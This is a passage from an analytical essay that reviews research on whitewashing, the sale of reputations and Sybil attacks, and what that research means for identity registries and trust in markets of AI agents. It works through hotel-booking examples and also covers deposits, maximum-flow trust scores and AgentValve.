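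$$\frac{V}{\alpha} - \lambda F.$$

In the paper's example, $\alpha$ is 0.1, poor players have $\lambda = 1$ and wealthy players have $\lambda = 0.01$. A cheat gains 1 and pays the fee again with probability 0.9, so a fee of just over 1.1 is enough to deter a poor player. The fee has to exceed about 111 to deter a wealthy player, because money matters a hundredth as much to them. But a poor player's lifetime of cooperation is worth 10, so no poor player would pay 111 to join. A fee of 5 would let everyone in, but the wealthy could cheat and rejoin as often as they liked.

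When players have many levels of wealth, the best compromise fee often excludes some of the poorest and is still too low to stop the richest from cheating. The same happens if players value money equally but have different amounts to gain from the game. That seems closer to the situation of AI agents, where one agent sells data requests for a few cents and another sells cargo space. A flat registration fee high enough to matter to the second could easily put the first out of business.

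A system that relies on penalties still needs some charge for identities. Prost designs a reputation system for scientific publishing that limits how much each identity can do and makes reputation easier to lose than to gain, but notes that neither measure works unless identities have a cost. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits as an alternative to fees, but prefer fees because an authority would have to decide when a deposit is forfeit. Their preferred solution overall is a free identifier that each person can get only once, which would remove the need to distrust newcomers.

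### Strangers in file-sharing networks

Computer scientists soon met the same problem in file-sharing networks, where many people download files without providing any. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated networks in which users could change names for free. Each download gave the recipient 7 points and took 1 from the provider, so an average score of 6 per round meant full cooperation. In the standard set-up, a third of users started out always providing files and a third never providing them. The rest reciprocated, and were more likely to help users who had given a lot relative to what they had taken. Over time, users tended to switch to whichever strategy seemed to score best.

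The users who never provided anything also took a new name after every transaction. When the reciprocating users helped all strangers, cooperation failed completely. Refusing all strangers worked well, but only if users shared their records. If each user remembered only their own dealings, two reciprocating users would refuse each other at their first meeting and, with no help to reciprocate, never start to cooperate. Even with shared records, refusal failed if nobody in the starting population cooperated unconditionally. Friedman and Resnick's dues avoid this problem because newcomers cooperate from the beginning and so acquire a record. If all the users of a new log refused to deal with unknown keys, no key could ever become known.

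Feldman and Lai's team preferred an adaptive policy. Each user tracks how many services strangers have recently provided and consumed, and helps the next stranger with a probability equal to the ratio of provided to consumed. With shared records, this did as well as refusing all strangers, as long as less than about 10 per cent of the population left after each round. When users had only their own records, it did much better than refusal.

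*Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang's survey of the field, suggests that such a policy may avoid some of the harm caused by distrusting newcomers. This seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick's theorem, probably because users in the simulation were less strategic than the theorem assumes. Only users who never provided anything changed their names, and users copied strategies that had done well instead of working out the best response. In a large market that had become generous to strangers, one established player could cheat and return under a new name with little effect on the average behaviour of strangers. If enough players noticed this, the ratio would fall and newcomers would be distrusted again. An adaptive policy could still prevent much of the harm in the meantime, particularly if most participants never try to cheat.

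The best-known result on the size of this loss is in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004). In the paper's model, each user has a fixed level of generosity and contributes only if that level exceeds the current cost of contributing. Feldman and Chuang explain that this cost is the inverse of the share of users who contribute, so it is 2 if half of them do and 4 if only a quarter do. When some users stop contributing, the cost rises for the rest, and if average generosity is too low, the system collapses.

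One remedy for free-riding is to give free-riders worse service. Whitewashers escape this by rejoining under new identities, so the penalty has to fall on every newcomer. The main finding is that this penalty seriously harms the system's performance only when turnover is high. The 2006 journal version likewise finds that penalising all newcomers is effective in many scenarios.

The two models have little in common. Friedman and Resnick's players are all selfish and differ only in their records, while the users in the other model differ in how generous they are. It is reassuring that in both models the loss from distrust depends on turnover.

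### What this means for new keys in a log

Suppose the log proves that a hotel promised the same forty rooms twice, and the hotel then switches to a new key. If airlines treat new keys the same as old ones, the hotel loses nothing by being caught. If they pay hotels with new keys only after the guests have stayed, or demand a discount, the hotel has to accept those terms again, so it does lose something by being caught. An honest hotel that has just joined faces the same terms.

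Friedman and Resnick's result implies that distrust of newcomers wastes less when it transfers value from them to established players than when it makes them begin with low-stakes dealings. By this reasoning, an airline should ask a new hotel for a discount on forty rooms instead of trying it out with five. But every meeting in the model has the same stakes, so the model leaves out the main advantage of a small first order, which is that it limits how much a cheat can take. An airline with stranded passengers might reasonably prefer the small order for that reason.

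The 5 per cent loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ is not an estimate for real markets either. In the model, cheating once brings in an extra 1, the same as one period of honest dealing. If one double promise earned as much as fifty honest deals, a single period of poor treatment would no longer deter it. The dues would have to be larger or last longer, and some honest newcomers would not join.

Turnover is likely to be a more serious problem for AI agents than it was for people on eBay. On BNB Smart Chain, about 72 per cent of the ERC-8004 registrations counted by September 2026 had appeared since mid-May, so a rule against trusting recent identifiers would apply to most of them. Friedman and Resnick's definition of a newcomer works better here because it depends on whether an identifier has a history of dealings, not on its age, so an owner gains nothing by registering keys early and leaving them unused.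 Partners in the model meet at random, so an owner also can't build up a history by having two of their own keys deal with each other, though they might be able to in a real log.

Companies that follow good security practice would lose the most. If a hotel gives each sub-agent a separate key that readers can't connect to the hotel, they will treat every key as a stranger. A key made for a single booking pays dues and disappears before it can benefit from them. Dues also stop working as a deterrent when identifiers are so short-lived, because too many cheats leave before the penalty can reach them. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, once $\alpha$ is above about 0.38, $\hat q$ would have to be greater than 1, so even collecting dues in every period would not make a cheat worse off.

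All of this concerns whitewashing. Players in the model have one identifier at a time and meet one partner in each period, so they can drop a name but can't split promises between two. Outside the model, a storage server's owner could pay dues on two keys, keep a clean record under each, and go on selling the same disk twice. The model's dues are just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating once, but a second key can bring in extra sales for as long as it lasts. To deter that, the charge for a new key would have to match everything its owner could expect to make from overselling, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

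## When does it pay to abandon or sell a good record?

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains one unit however long they have traded. But real customers place bigger orders with sellers they trust, so a good record also gives its owner more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that attracts business through its reputation and can replace its identity, and work out when it is profitable to sacrifice the reputation for a quick gain. They focus on registries such as ERC-8004, but the mathematics applies to any market where identities are easy to replace.

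### What a cheat can take in one period

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's record. The reputation level $F$ is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity $M$ is how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine the volume $v(F,M)$, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent each period. Each number matters more when the other is high, so a perfect score from two customers attracts little business. Gatta and colleagues use $v = \sqrt{FM}$ in their numerical work, so the largest possible volume is 1.

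An honest agent earns a fee $f$ on each unit of volume and bears the cost of its effort, which improves its later ratings. A cheat keeps a share $\theta$ of the volume, loses some or all of its record and pays a reset cost $\kappa^R$ to resume business. The market may also require a deposit of $\kappa^S$ per unit of volume, which a cheat forfeits. Each unit of deposit costs an honest agent $a$ per period, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

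Suppose airlines pay a hotel half the price of their rooms in advance, and the hotel makes a profit of 5 per cent on honest bookings. Then $f$ is 0.05, and $\theta$ is 0.5 because the hotel could keep the advance payments and provide no rooms.

In a single period, cheating yields $(\theta - \kappa^S)v - \kappa^R$. Honest work with the least possible effort yields $fv - a\kappa^S v$. Subtracting one from the other shows that cheating yields more when

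$$\bigl[\theta - f - \kappa^S(1-a)\bigr]\,v > \kappa^R.$$

The factor $1-a$ appears because the cheat loses the deposit but avoids the cost of keeping it locked up. If the reset cost is 0.05 and there is no deposit, the bracket is 0.45 and cheating pays once the volume exceeds $0.05/0.45$, or about 0.11. A deposit of 30 per cent of volume, with $a = 0.02$, shrinks the bracket to 0.156 and raises the threshold to about 0.32. An agent with a score of 0.9 would pass the lower threshold at a maturity of 0.014 and the higher one at 0.11. A deposit of about 41 per cent of volume would remove the one-period gain even at the largest volume.

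### Adding the value of future business

This comparison ignores what a good record will earn later. An agent that cheats at a volume of 0.2 makes more this period and may regret it for years. To find the best policy, Gatta and colleagues give each record a value $V$, the most its owner can earn from it over time:

$$V = \max\Bigl\{(\theta-\kappa^S)v - \kappa^R + \beta V_{\text{cheat}},\;\; (f - a\kappa^S)v + \max_q\bigl[\beta V_{\text{honest}}(q) - c(q)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

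Here $V_{\text{cheat}}$ is the value of the agent's record after it cheats, and $V_{\text{honest}}(q)$ is the record's value after an honest period with effort $q$, which costs $c(q)$. The discount factor $\beta$ is how much a unit of income in the next period is worth now. If clients arrive often, periods are short and $\beta$ is close to 1. An owner who plans to retire after this period has a $\beta$ of 0, so the one-period condition applies.

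A better record brings in more fees for as long as the agent keeps it, and it also increases the amount the agent can steal today. Gatta and colleagues prove that a better record is never worth less to its owner than a worse one, but the temptation to cheat may rise or fall as the record improves.

The direction is easiest to see when records change so slowly that an honest agent keeps the same volume forever and a cheat's new identity never grows. Without a deposit, the temptation then rises with volume if

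$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}.$$

The left side is what an agent can steal from one unit of volume, and the right side is the present value of all the fees on that unit. In the hotel example, the two sides are equal at $\beta = 0.9$. The table compares the two choices for a more patient and a less patient hotel, assuming a new identity attracts a volume of 0.01.

| Volume | Cheat now, $\beta=0.8$ | Stay honest, $\beta=0.8$ | Cheat now, $\beta=0.95$ | Stay honest, $\beta=0.95$ |
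|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.202 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.452 | 0.250 | 0.460 | 1.000 |

The patient hotel never cheats, although the one-period condition favours cheating at any volume above 0.11. The impatient hotel stays honest until its volume passes about 0.19, then cheats. Customers who choose the agent with the longest and best record would choose the one with the most reason to cheat them.

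These figures overstate how well reputation deters cheating, because a cheat in this limiting case never recovers. Suppose a new identity gets no business for $n$ periods and then regains the old volume. A patient hotel at full volume gives up $n+1$ periods of fees when it cheats. With $\beta = 0.95$, these fees are worth $1 - 0.95^{\,n+1}$, and the hotel's net gain from cheating is 0.45. So cheating pays only if the hotel can regain its old volume after ten or fewer empty periods. How quickly customers come to trust a new key may therefore matter more than what the key costs.

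### The numerical experiments

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, with $\theta = 0.7$, $f = 0.06$ and a reset cost of 0.05. They divided reputation level and maturity into 300 steps each and measured the share of combinations at which cheating is profitable. Larger deposits and more patience generally reduced this share.

They compared two outcomes for an agent that cheated. In one, it had to start again with a new identity. In the other, it kept its name and maturity but received a bad rating. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to start again. A new identity may be easy to get, but the agent loses everything the old one had earned. If customers treated a proven double promise as one bad rating among thousands of good ones, the hotel would keep most of its business. An agent free to choose would take whichever outcome was better for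 it. In *Reputation and Communication*, another model of online sellers, sellers take a new identity once their reputation falls below the level at which newcomers start.

The simple formula worked well when each period counted for a thousandth of an agent's record. With $\beta = 0.9$, it implies that agents with a volume above about 0.45 cheat if there is no deposit, and that a deposit of about 8 per cent of volume would stop them. The formula was less accurate when each period counted for a tenth or a fifth of the record, and temptation sometimes rose over one part of the range and fell over another. A market that weights recent ratings heavily therefore needs the full calculation.

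### When a deposit loses its force

If $a$ is 0.02, a deposit of 0.3 would keep even the impatient hotel honest at every volume, but about 0.22 would be enough because the hotel also has future fees to lose. The 41 per cent from the one-period condition is safer because it works no matter how quickly a cheat can rebuild a good record.

The cost of locking up money complicates this. When records change slowly, the effect of volume on temptation depends on the sign of

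$$(\theta - \kappa^S)(1-\beta) - f + a\kappa^S.$$

A larger deposit lowers this expression only if $a$ is less than $1-\beta$. If the two are equal, the total cost of keeping the deposit locked forever equals the deposit. The owner never gets the money back and earns nothing on it, so the threat of losing it deters little. If $a$ is greater than $1-\beta$, a larger deposit can increase the temptation for agents with a lot of business.

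Gatta and colleagues show that this does not make any honest agent cheat, as long as records change slowly and $a$ stays below the fee. They leave open what happens when a deposit costs more to maintain than the agent earns in fees, but suspect the deposit could then defeat its own purpose. They suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting deposits in assets that have few other uses. Letting agents withdraw their money when they leave honestly should also help, though no agent in the model leaves.

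Deposits also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort of agents that never cheat, and may reduce it, because each extra customer brings in less profit. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

### Buying a good name

An owner can also profit from a good record by selling it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers cannot see when the owner changes. In this model there are always buyers for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

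*Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) explains why competent owners wouldn't be the only buyers of good names. An incompetent owner has a strong reason to buy a reputation because, unlike a competent one, they can't build it by doing good work. If only competent owners bought good names, customers would trust those names completely and pay the most for them. That would make the names most attractive to incompetent owners, whose prospects under a new name are poor.

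A later model illustrates how much trade can dilute a record. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, lets retiring sellers pass their names on to new ones. *Tadelis (2001)* (2016), a set of reading notes on the paper, gives formulas for a version in which each seller works for two periods. Suppose half of all sellers are competent and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the rest make no effort and always fail. Every name with a past success would belong to a competent seller if names were not traded, but with trade, half of those names have passed to new owners. If the new owners are a representative sample of new sellers, half of them are incompetent, so only 75 per cent of successful names have a competent owner.

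An equivocation log has the same weakness when owners can transfer identities. The current owner of a key with a clean five-year record may have held it for only a week. A customer can use the log to verify that whoever held the key kept its promises, but not to verify that the next promise comes from the same party.

The quality of a record may also affect who buys it. Mailath and Samuelson found in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (1998) that competent firms are most likely to buy average reputations and try to improve them. Incompetent firms buy either low reputations or high ones, which they then run down. If agents' identities trade in the same way, the best records for sale would deserve extra suspicion.

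The hotel example suggests when a thief would outbid an honest buyer. An honest buyer could build a record instead, so a bought one is worth only the fees it brings in during the time saved. If building takes ten periods without business, those fees come to about 0.40 of the hotel's volume at $\beta = 0.95$. A thief who cannot run a hotel and only wants the advance payments would offer up to 0.50. The honest buyer would offer more only if building a record took 14 periods or longer. Airlines could remove the thief's reason to bid by paying after the stay, since there would be no advance payments to take.

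Trade in names also has a benefit. Sellers close to retirement normally have little reason to keep working hard, but a good name fetches a price, and Tadelis (2002) finds that with such a market old sellers have as much incentive as young ones. But Filipovich (2000) shows that in various economies trade in names does not improve the quality of what people sell and can make it worse. Whether trade helps seems to depend on who is in the market. By the formulas in the reading notes, trade reduces the premium for a successful name from 0.50 to 0.33 in the example above. If 90 per cent of sellers are competent and succeed 90 per cent of the time, trade raises the premium from 0.15 to 0.24, because many good newcomers buy names and a seller without one looks worse.

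### If customers can see the sale

Tadelis's argument relies on customers not seeing the sale, but the transfer of an ERC-8004 token is public. A customer could check when the token last moved and ignore the record from before that date.

Customers may still trust a good name after they see it sold. Hakenes and Peitz model the sale of German doctors' practices, where patients notice a new doctor. The most profitable patients are those with private insurance, who are also the most likely to leave. A good doctor would keep them, while a bad one would lose many after one period, so good doctors offer more for practices that have them. Patients therefore have reason to trust the new doctor. In *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, Deb (2012) also finds equilibria in which customers see a respected name change hands and keep trusting it, and competent firms can distinguish themselves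 by the names they buy.

These results are encouraging for visible transfers, but a bad doctor in the model only provides poor treatment until patients leave. Someone who buys a hotel's identity can collect a season of advance payments before the first guest arrives and discovers the fraud. The buyer already has the money by then, so losing customers afterwards is less of a deterrent.

Owners can also hide a sale by handing over the private key to the wallet that holds the token. The registry records no transfer, because the token stays in the same wallet. The seller may keep a copy of the key, but a thief who buys the identity to use for a few days might accept that risk.

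### What the model leaves out

Gatta and colleagues chose their parameters to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from a market. They leave the use of real data on agents' reputations and payments for later work. Existing registries may not yet offer much to test, because agents there typically earn too little to make cheating worthwhile.

*Names and Reputations*, a study of residential plumbing firms, finds that a firm with a complaint record one standard deviation above the mean is 133 per cent more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records are less likely to do so. Businesses evidently do abandon bad records, even though changing a name costs money. But these firms were escaping complaints they already had, and the study does not show whether a firm with an excellent record would deliberately sacrifice it.

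Each agent in the model also has one identity at a time, and Gatta and colleagues leave owners of several identities to future research. They assume that cheating always damages the record. This is roughly right for a seller who takes the money and disappears, but not for one who splits promises between two keys. As long as nobody notices, the splitter loses no future business, pays no reset cost and forfeits no deposit. The terms that made the patient hotel honest then drop out of the comparison, and cheating pays at any volume whenever $\theta$ is greater than $f$.

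## Can participants work out which identities belong to one party?

An owner who splits conflicting promises between two keys benefits only while nobody connects the keys. Other participants might try to connect them by testing newcomers, asking around or looking for suspicious similarities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that strangers on a network can't do this reliably unless an authority vouches for each identity. Many later researchers have therefore tried to make extra identifiers useless rather than find their owners. This can protect votes, ratings and payments, but it does much less for an equivocation log.

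### Testing for separate resources

Douceur assumes unusually good conditions, in which every message reaches every member within a known time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and members can use cryptography to talk in private. Each honest member presents one identifier, such as the hash of a public key, while a dishonest member may present many. Members know each other only through messages. Without an authority, a member can accept an identifier after testing it directly, or because others vouch for it using identifiers the member has already accepted.

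The only direct way for two parties to show that they are two is to do something that one party could not do alone. Douceur suggests testing communication, storage or computing power. A member could accept only replies that arrive within a short time, or ask each identifier to store a large file of random data and later produce excerpts from it. To test computing power, the member sends a random number $y$ and asks for two values $x$ and $z$ such that the last $n$ bits of

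$$H(x \,\|\, y \,\|\, z)$$

are all zero. With a good hash function, the only way to find them is trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

The test can't demand more than the weakest honest member is able to do. If that member has resources $r_M$ and a dishonest party has $r_f$, the dishonest party can therefore present at least

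$$g = \left\lfloor \frac{r_f}{r_M} \right\rfloor$$

identifiers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a network has 9,000 honest members, and one dishonest party has 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest of them. This party can solve 1,000 puzzles in the time allowed for one, so it can hold 1,000 of the network's 10,000 identifiers. That gives it 10 per cent of the votes instead of about 0.01 per cent. A harder puzzle would reduce its share but would also exclude honest members. To limit the party to one identifier, the puzzle would have to be more than 500 times as hard, and only members with more than 500 times the weakest member's power could solve it in time. A party that wants to split its promises needs only two identifiers, so twice the weakest member's power is enough.

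Even these limits apply only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the network tests newcomers one after another, a party can use the same computer to solve the puzzle for each identifier in turn. At one test an hour, the weakest machine in the network could collect 8,760 identifiers in a year.

Storage is a partial exception, because a member can keep asking for new excerpts and drop any identifier that fails to produce them. But the test only works if the random data fills most of a machine's disk, which leaves little room for anything else. Douceur suggests that the stored data could be useful instead, such as encrypted files the tester wants to keep. Networks can also repeat computing puzzles at intervals, but Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that computing power is mostly a one-time purchase, so an attacker can recover even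 a high initial cost over time.

### Vouching

Members could avoid most of this testing by accepting any identifier that $q$ accepted identifiers vouch for. But if $q$ is 100, the party that has already passed 1,000 tests can use 100 of its identifiers to vouch for as many new ones as it likes, without solving any more puzzles. A group of dishonest parties can do the same if it has at least $q$ members, or enough resources to get $q$ identifiers through the direct test.

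Raising $q$ to 1,500 prevents this only if the honest members coordinate their tests. Otherwise the party can present 1,000 identifiers to one group of 1,500 members today, a different 1,000 to another group tomorrow, and so on. The 9,000 honest members make up six such groups, so the party ends up with 6,000 identifiers that enough honest members vouch for. Because that is more than 1,500, the party can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even a party with the minimum resources gets one identifier from each group. Douceur gives the total as $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$, where $|C|$ is the number of honest members, which is six here.

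To close this gap, all 9,000 members would have to set their tests at the same time. Douceur shows that this is possible with computing puzzles, because a machine can combine the puzzles it receives and solve them together. The testers can also detect a party that uses one combined solution for two identifiers. Simultaneous testing is probably impossible with storage, because space that holds one tester's data can't also hold another's. Even with simultaneous tests, a party with 1,000 times the minimum resources would still get 1,000 identifiers.

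### What Douceur's result does and doesn't rule out

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless a network meets demanding conditions. All members must have nearly identical resources, and they must all test every identifier at the same time. If they rely on vouching, each new identifier must also have more vouchers than there are failures in the whole system.

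Douceur proves his lemmas, but his claim that no large network can realistically meet these conditions is a judgement. It is hard to dispute for AI agents, whose owners range from hobbyists with a laptop to companies with data centres. Ten similar firms might meet the conditions, but they would probably know each other already. In 2025, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* still attributed the vulnerability of peer-to-peer networks to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

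Participants may still catch a careless owner, such as one who mentions both keys in the same message. But they can't rule out a hidden connection, which a customer would want to do before relying on two keys as separate suppliers.

A system can easily depend on an authority without its designers realising it. The storage system CFS named each machine partly by a hash of its internet address, so its protection against one party posing as many relied on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated proposal, a privacy feature for internet addresses, would undermine this protection.

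An authority alone does not solve the problem either. Levine and colleagues note that Douceur offers no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identifier. According to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, tying accounts to real people is often the most problematic part of defending a centralised system. About half of the 90 papers that Levine and colleagues classified either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution.

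### Rules that make extra identifiers useless

Participants who can't find the extra identifiers could try to keep them from bringing any advantage. Sometimes an easy check on the claim itself is enough. Levine and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number. A claim to have found the factors is no more convincing from a thousand identifiers than from one, because anyone can check it by multiplying the factors.

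Prices can also remove the advantage. Suppose a hotel auctions two blocks of rooms and accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the other bidders get. Airline A bids 100 for both blocks together and has no use for only one. Airline C values the pair at 80, so it can't win under its own name without paying 100. Instead, it enters as two bidders, C1 and C2, who each bid 100 for a different block. They win because their bids total 200. The other bidders would get a value of 100 without C1, and they still get 100 with it, from C2's winning bid, so C1 pays nothing. The same holds for C2.

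Levine and colleagues report that Yokoo and co-authors described attacks of this kind, which economists call false-name bidding. The remedy is to price the goods so that a bundle never costs more than its parts bought separately. A bidder then saves nothing by using two names, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know who is behind them. This remedy doesn't work for double promises, because the gain comes from selling the same room twice, not from how the hotel sets its prices.

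### Copying a reputation

Many reputation systems represent trust as a graph, in which each identifier is a point and each arrow is a good rating from one identifier to another. A formula then turns the graph into scores. The formula is symmetric if it uses only the shape of the graph, so that renaming the identifiers would not change any point's score. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric formula is proof against Sybils (one party's extra identifiers), even though symmetry sounds like a basic requirement of fairness.

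In the proof, as Levine and colleagues summarise it, an attacker copies the whole graph. Suppose hotel B has the highest score among 500 identifiers and M has the lowest. M creates 500 new identifiers and has them rate one another exactly as the originals do. The market now contains two identical graphs, and their shape gives no way to tell which came first. B's copy must therefore have the same score as B, so M owns an identifier that ties for first place. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger theorem that no symmetric formula can protect the ranking, even if the attacker can add only one identifier.

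A single Sybil can often multiply a page's score by three or four under PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search ranking. A page's PageRank is the share of time an imaginary surfer spends there while following random links and occasionally jumping to a random page. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) explains that a page can raise its score by linking only to a Sybil page that links straight back. The surfer then returns every two steps until the next jump, which typically comes after about seven steps.

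### Measuring trust from a known starting point

A reader can defeat the copying trick by measuring trust from an identifier they already know to be honest. No arrows lead from there into the copied graph, so the copies receive no trust. One such formula, based on maximum flow, treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and scores each identifier by how much could flow to it from the starting point. Trust can reach a Sybil only through arrows from other parties to the attacker, so no Sybil can score higher than the attacker could have scored under one name.

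Loiseau says that maximum flow does not protect the ranking, while Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it does. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose M receives 5 units of trust from the starting point, and B receives 3 directly and another 5 through M, so M scores 5 and B scores 8. M then splits into two identifiers, one with the incoming link and the other with the link to B. Trust can no longer flow through M to B, so B's score drops to 3, and M's first identifier, which still scores 5, overtakes it.

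According to Loiseau, the PathRank formula protects both scores and rankings from manipulation. It ranks identifiers by the length of their shortest chain of trust from the starting point. A participant M can interfere only with identifiers whose shortest chain runs through M, and those already rank below M.

Hopcroft and Sheldon propose a different score, the probability that their surfer reaches a page before the next jump. A page can't raise this score by changing its own links. Sybils help only if some of the surfer's walks start from them, so they are useless if every walk starts from a known, trusted page. If walks can also start from new identifiers, an attacker with enough of them can push everyone else's score close to zero. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strict, because a formula fails it if a single party can improve its rank at all, though a system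 that limits the damage may still be good enough.

As Levine and colleagues observe, this protection comes at newcomers' expense, much like Friedman and Resnick's dues.

The protection is also incomplete because these formulas limit each identifier's score separately. Stannat and colleagues argue that the total matters too. Under maximum flow, M could place 100 Sybils behind its one incoming link and each could score 5, because the formula calculates each score as if the whole flow were available to that identifier. If customers paid each supplier in advance up to its score, M could collect 500 units even though the link carries a flow of only 5.

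### AgentValve

One solution is to make all of an attacker's identifiers share the same trust. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments between AI agents in markets that anyone can join. Earlier systems used it to limit spam, votes and marketplace fraud. SybilGuard, a related defence, relied on real-world friendships, which are hard to fake in large numbers. Levine and colleagues doubted that it would suit file-sharing networks, because users may have few friends there and must exchange keys with them outside the network.

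In AgentValve, each trust link has a capacity in money. An airline's agent that wants to pay a hotel 5 units needs a chain of links to the hotel with 5 units free on each link, or several chains that add up to 5. The program reserves this capacity when it makes the payment, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the customer's feedback:

| Customer's feedback | Reserved capacity | New trust |
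|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes free again | Direct link to the hotel grows by 5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes free again | None |
| Negative | Disappears for good | None |

Zhang and colleagues divide the agents into an honest group $\mathbb{H}$ and an adversarial group $\mathbb{A}$. At time $t$, let $C_t(\mathbb{H},\mathbb{A})$ be the total capacity of the links from honest agents to adversarial ones. Let $F_{\mathbb{H}}(t)$ be the most that honest agents could lose on payments that are unresolved or that the program would still allow. They prove that

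$$F_{\mathbb{H}}(t) \le C_t(\mathbb{H},\mathbb{A}).$$

In their illustration, two links worth 10 each lead from honest agents to an attacker, who can therefore take at most 20. The attacker then creates four Sybils connected to one another by links worth as much as 1,000. The limit is still 20, because every payment from an honest agent has to cross one of the two original links.

A new provider can buy its first link from a TrustRoot, one of a set of agents that the designers assume are honest. A link worth $W$ costs a nonrefundable fee of $W$. An attacker who splits the same total fee among a thousand new identifiers gets no more capacity than with one.

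Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 Sybils, both on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and on synthetic networks. They compared it with two policies that set spending limits by the number of good reviews or by the total value of the reviewed transactions. Under both policies, 10,000 Sybils multiplied the possible loss by 10,000, while under AgentValve it stayed at the original limit. The tests show that the program behaves as the theorem predicts, but they held the honest agents' links to the attacker fixed, so they don't measure how freely real agents would trust others.

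Authorising a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices. That is too much for a data request that costs a few cents, but negligible compared with the price of forty hotel rooms.

More seriously, AgentValve blocks honest payments between agents with too little trust connecting them. The network derived from Ethereum had only 1,055 members and 1,628 links. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were too large for any combination of routes, and the program allowed 50 under the loosest limits Zhang and colleagues tried. On a synthetic network with 8,192 members and six links per member, the same limits allowed every payment. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market but frustrate people in a new one.

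Dishonest customers can also destroy capacity on the links along a route by paying through honest agents and then complaining for no reason. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most $H_{\max}$ links, each unit such customers have paid to honest agents can destroy at most $H_{\max}-1$ units of capacity between honest agents. In the worst case they constructed, with 16 links, each unit paid destroyed 15 units of capacity.

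The limit on losses applies at any one moment, not to the total over time. Satisfied customers add capacity, so an attacker can behave well for a while and build up more to steal, much like the agents in Gatta and colleagues' model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that customers may not discover a fraud before the feedback deadline. The attacker can then reuse the reserved capacity. This would be a particular problem for rooms booked weeks ahead, since guests may learn of a double booking only when they arrive. A later deadline would help but would tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

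### Clues from timing, behaviour and models

Participants could instead look for signs that two identifiers have the same owner. One sign is a shared source of first funds, which Xiong and colleagues used to group ERC-8004 reviewers. Another is network delay. In *Web3 Sybil avoidance using network latency*, Stokkink, Ileri and colleagues (2023) measure how long a message takes to reach an identifier and come back. Two identifiers with the same delay may be running on one machine. An attacker can lengthen the delay but can't shorten it below what the physical connection allows.

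The basic system, SybilSys, works if attackers don't manipulate the delay. An enhanced version looks for patterns in the flow of messages that reveal attackers who do. In emulated networks and a real deployment, it connected users to real participants even when 99 per cent of identifiers were Sybils.

Stokkink and colleagues try to detect many identifiers running on one machine. They explicitly exclude attackers who use several machines, and they assume that honest participants run one identifier per machine. Neither choice suits AI agents very well, because a hotel that wants to split its promises can rent a second server, and a hosting company may run agents for hundreds of unrelated hotels on the same equipment. If agents communicate through a central platform, measuring the delay between them may also be impossible.

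SybilSys can tolerate mistakes that an auditor can't. Its users need only one honest neighbour, so they lose little by avoiding a few honest participants, whereas an auditor who wrongly links two suppliers could ruin them both. Suppose a log contains 10,000 keys, and 100 pairs of them secretly share an owner. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in a thousand would flag about 50,000 innocent pairs. Even if it caught all 100 real pairs, only about one flagged pair in 500 would have a common owner. The auditor could compare only hotels in the same town, but many of the remaining pairs would be genuine competitors with similar customers and prices.

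Fingerprinting means trying to recognise the AI model behind an agent from its answers to chosen questions. This does not identify the principal, because thousands of principals may share a model. Agents from two rival hotels would match if both hotels used the same commercial model, and one hotel could avoid a match by using a different model for each of its two keys. A match would be stronger evidence if the model were rare, such as one a company had trained further on its own data, though the company might also sell that model to other hotels.

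Writing style and negotiating habits are also weak evidence of common ownership, because agents get many of them from the model and the software around it, which agents with different owners may share. Owners can also instruct two agents to write and bargain differently, which is much easier than keeping up two styles by hand. These clues can still help an investigator decide which suppliers to question first.

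### Two bookings within the limit

Suppose a hotel's owner has two keys, B1 and B2. One airline trusts B1 with up to $10,000, and another trusts B2 with the same amount. The owner promises both airlines the same forty rooms and collects $10,000 in advance from each. AgentValve allows both payments because neither exceeds the airline's trust limit. The owner could also have taken $20,000 from the same two airlines with one key, so the second key has not increased the possible loss.

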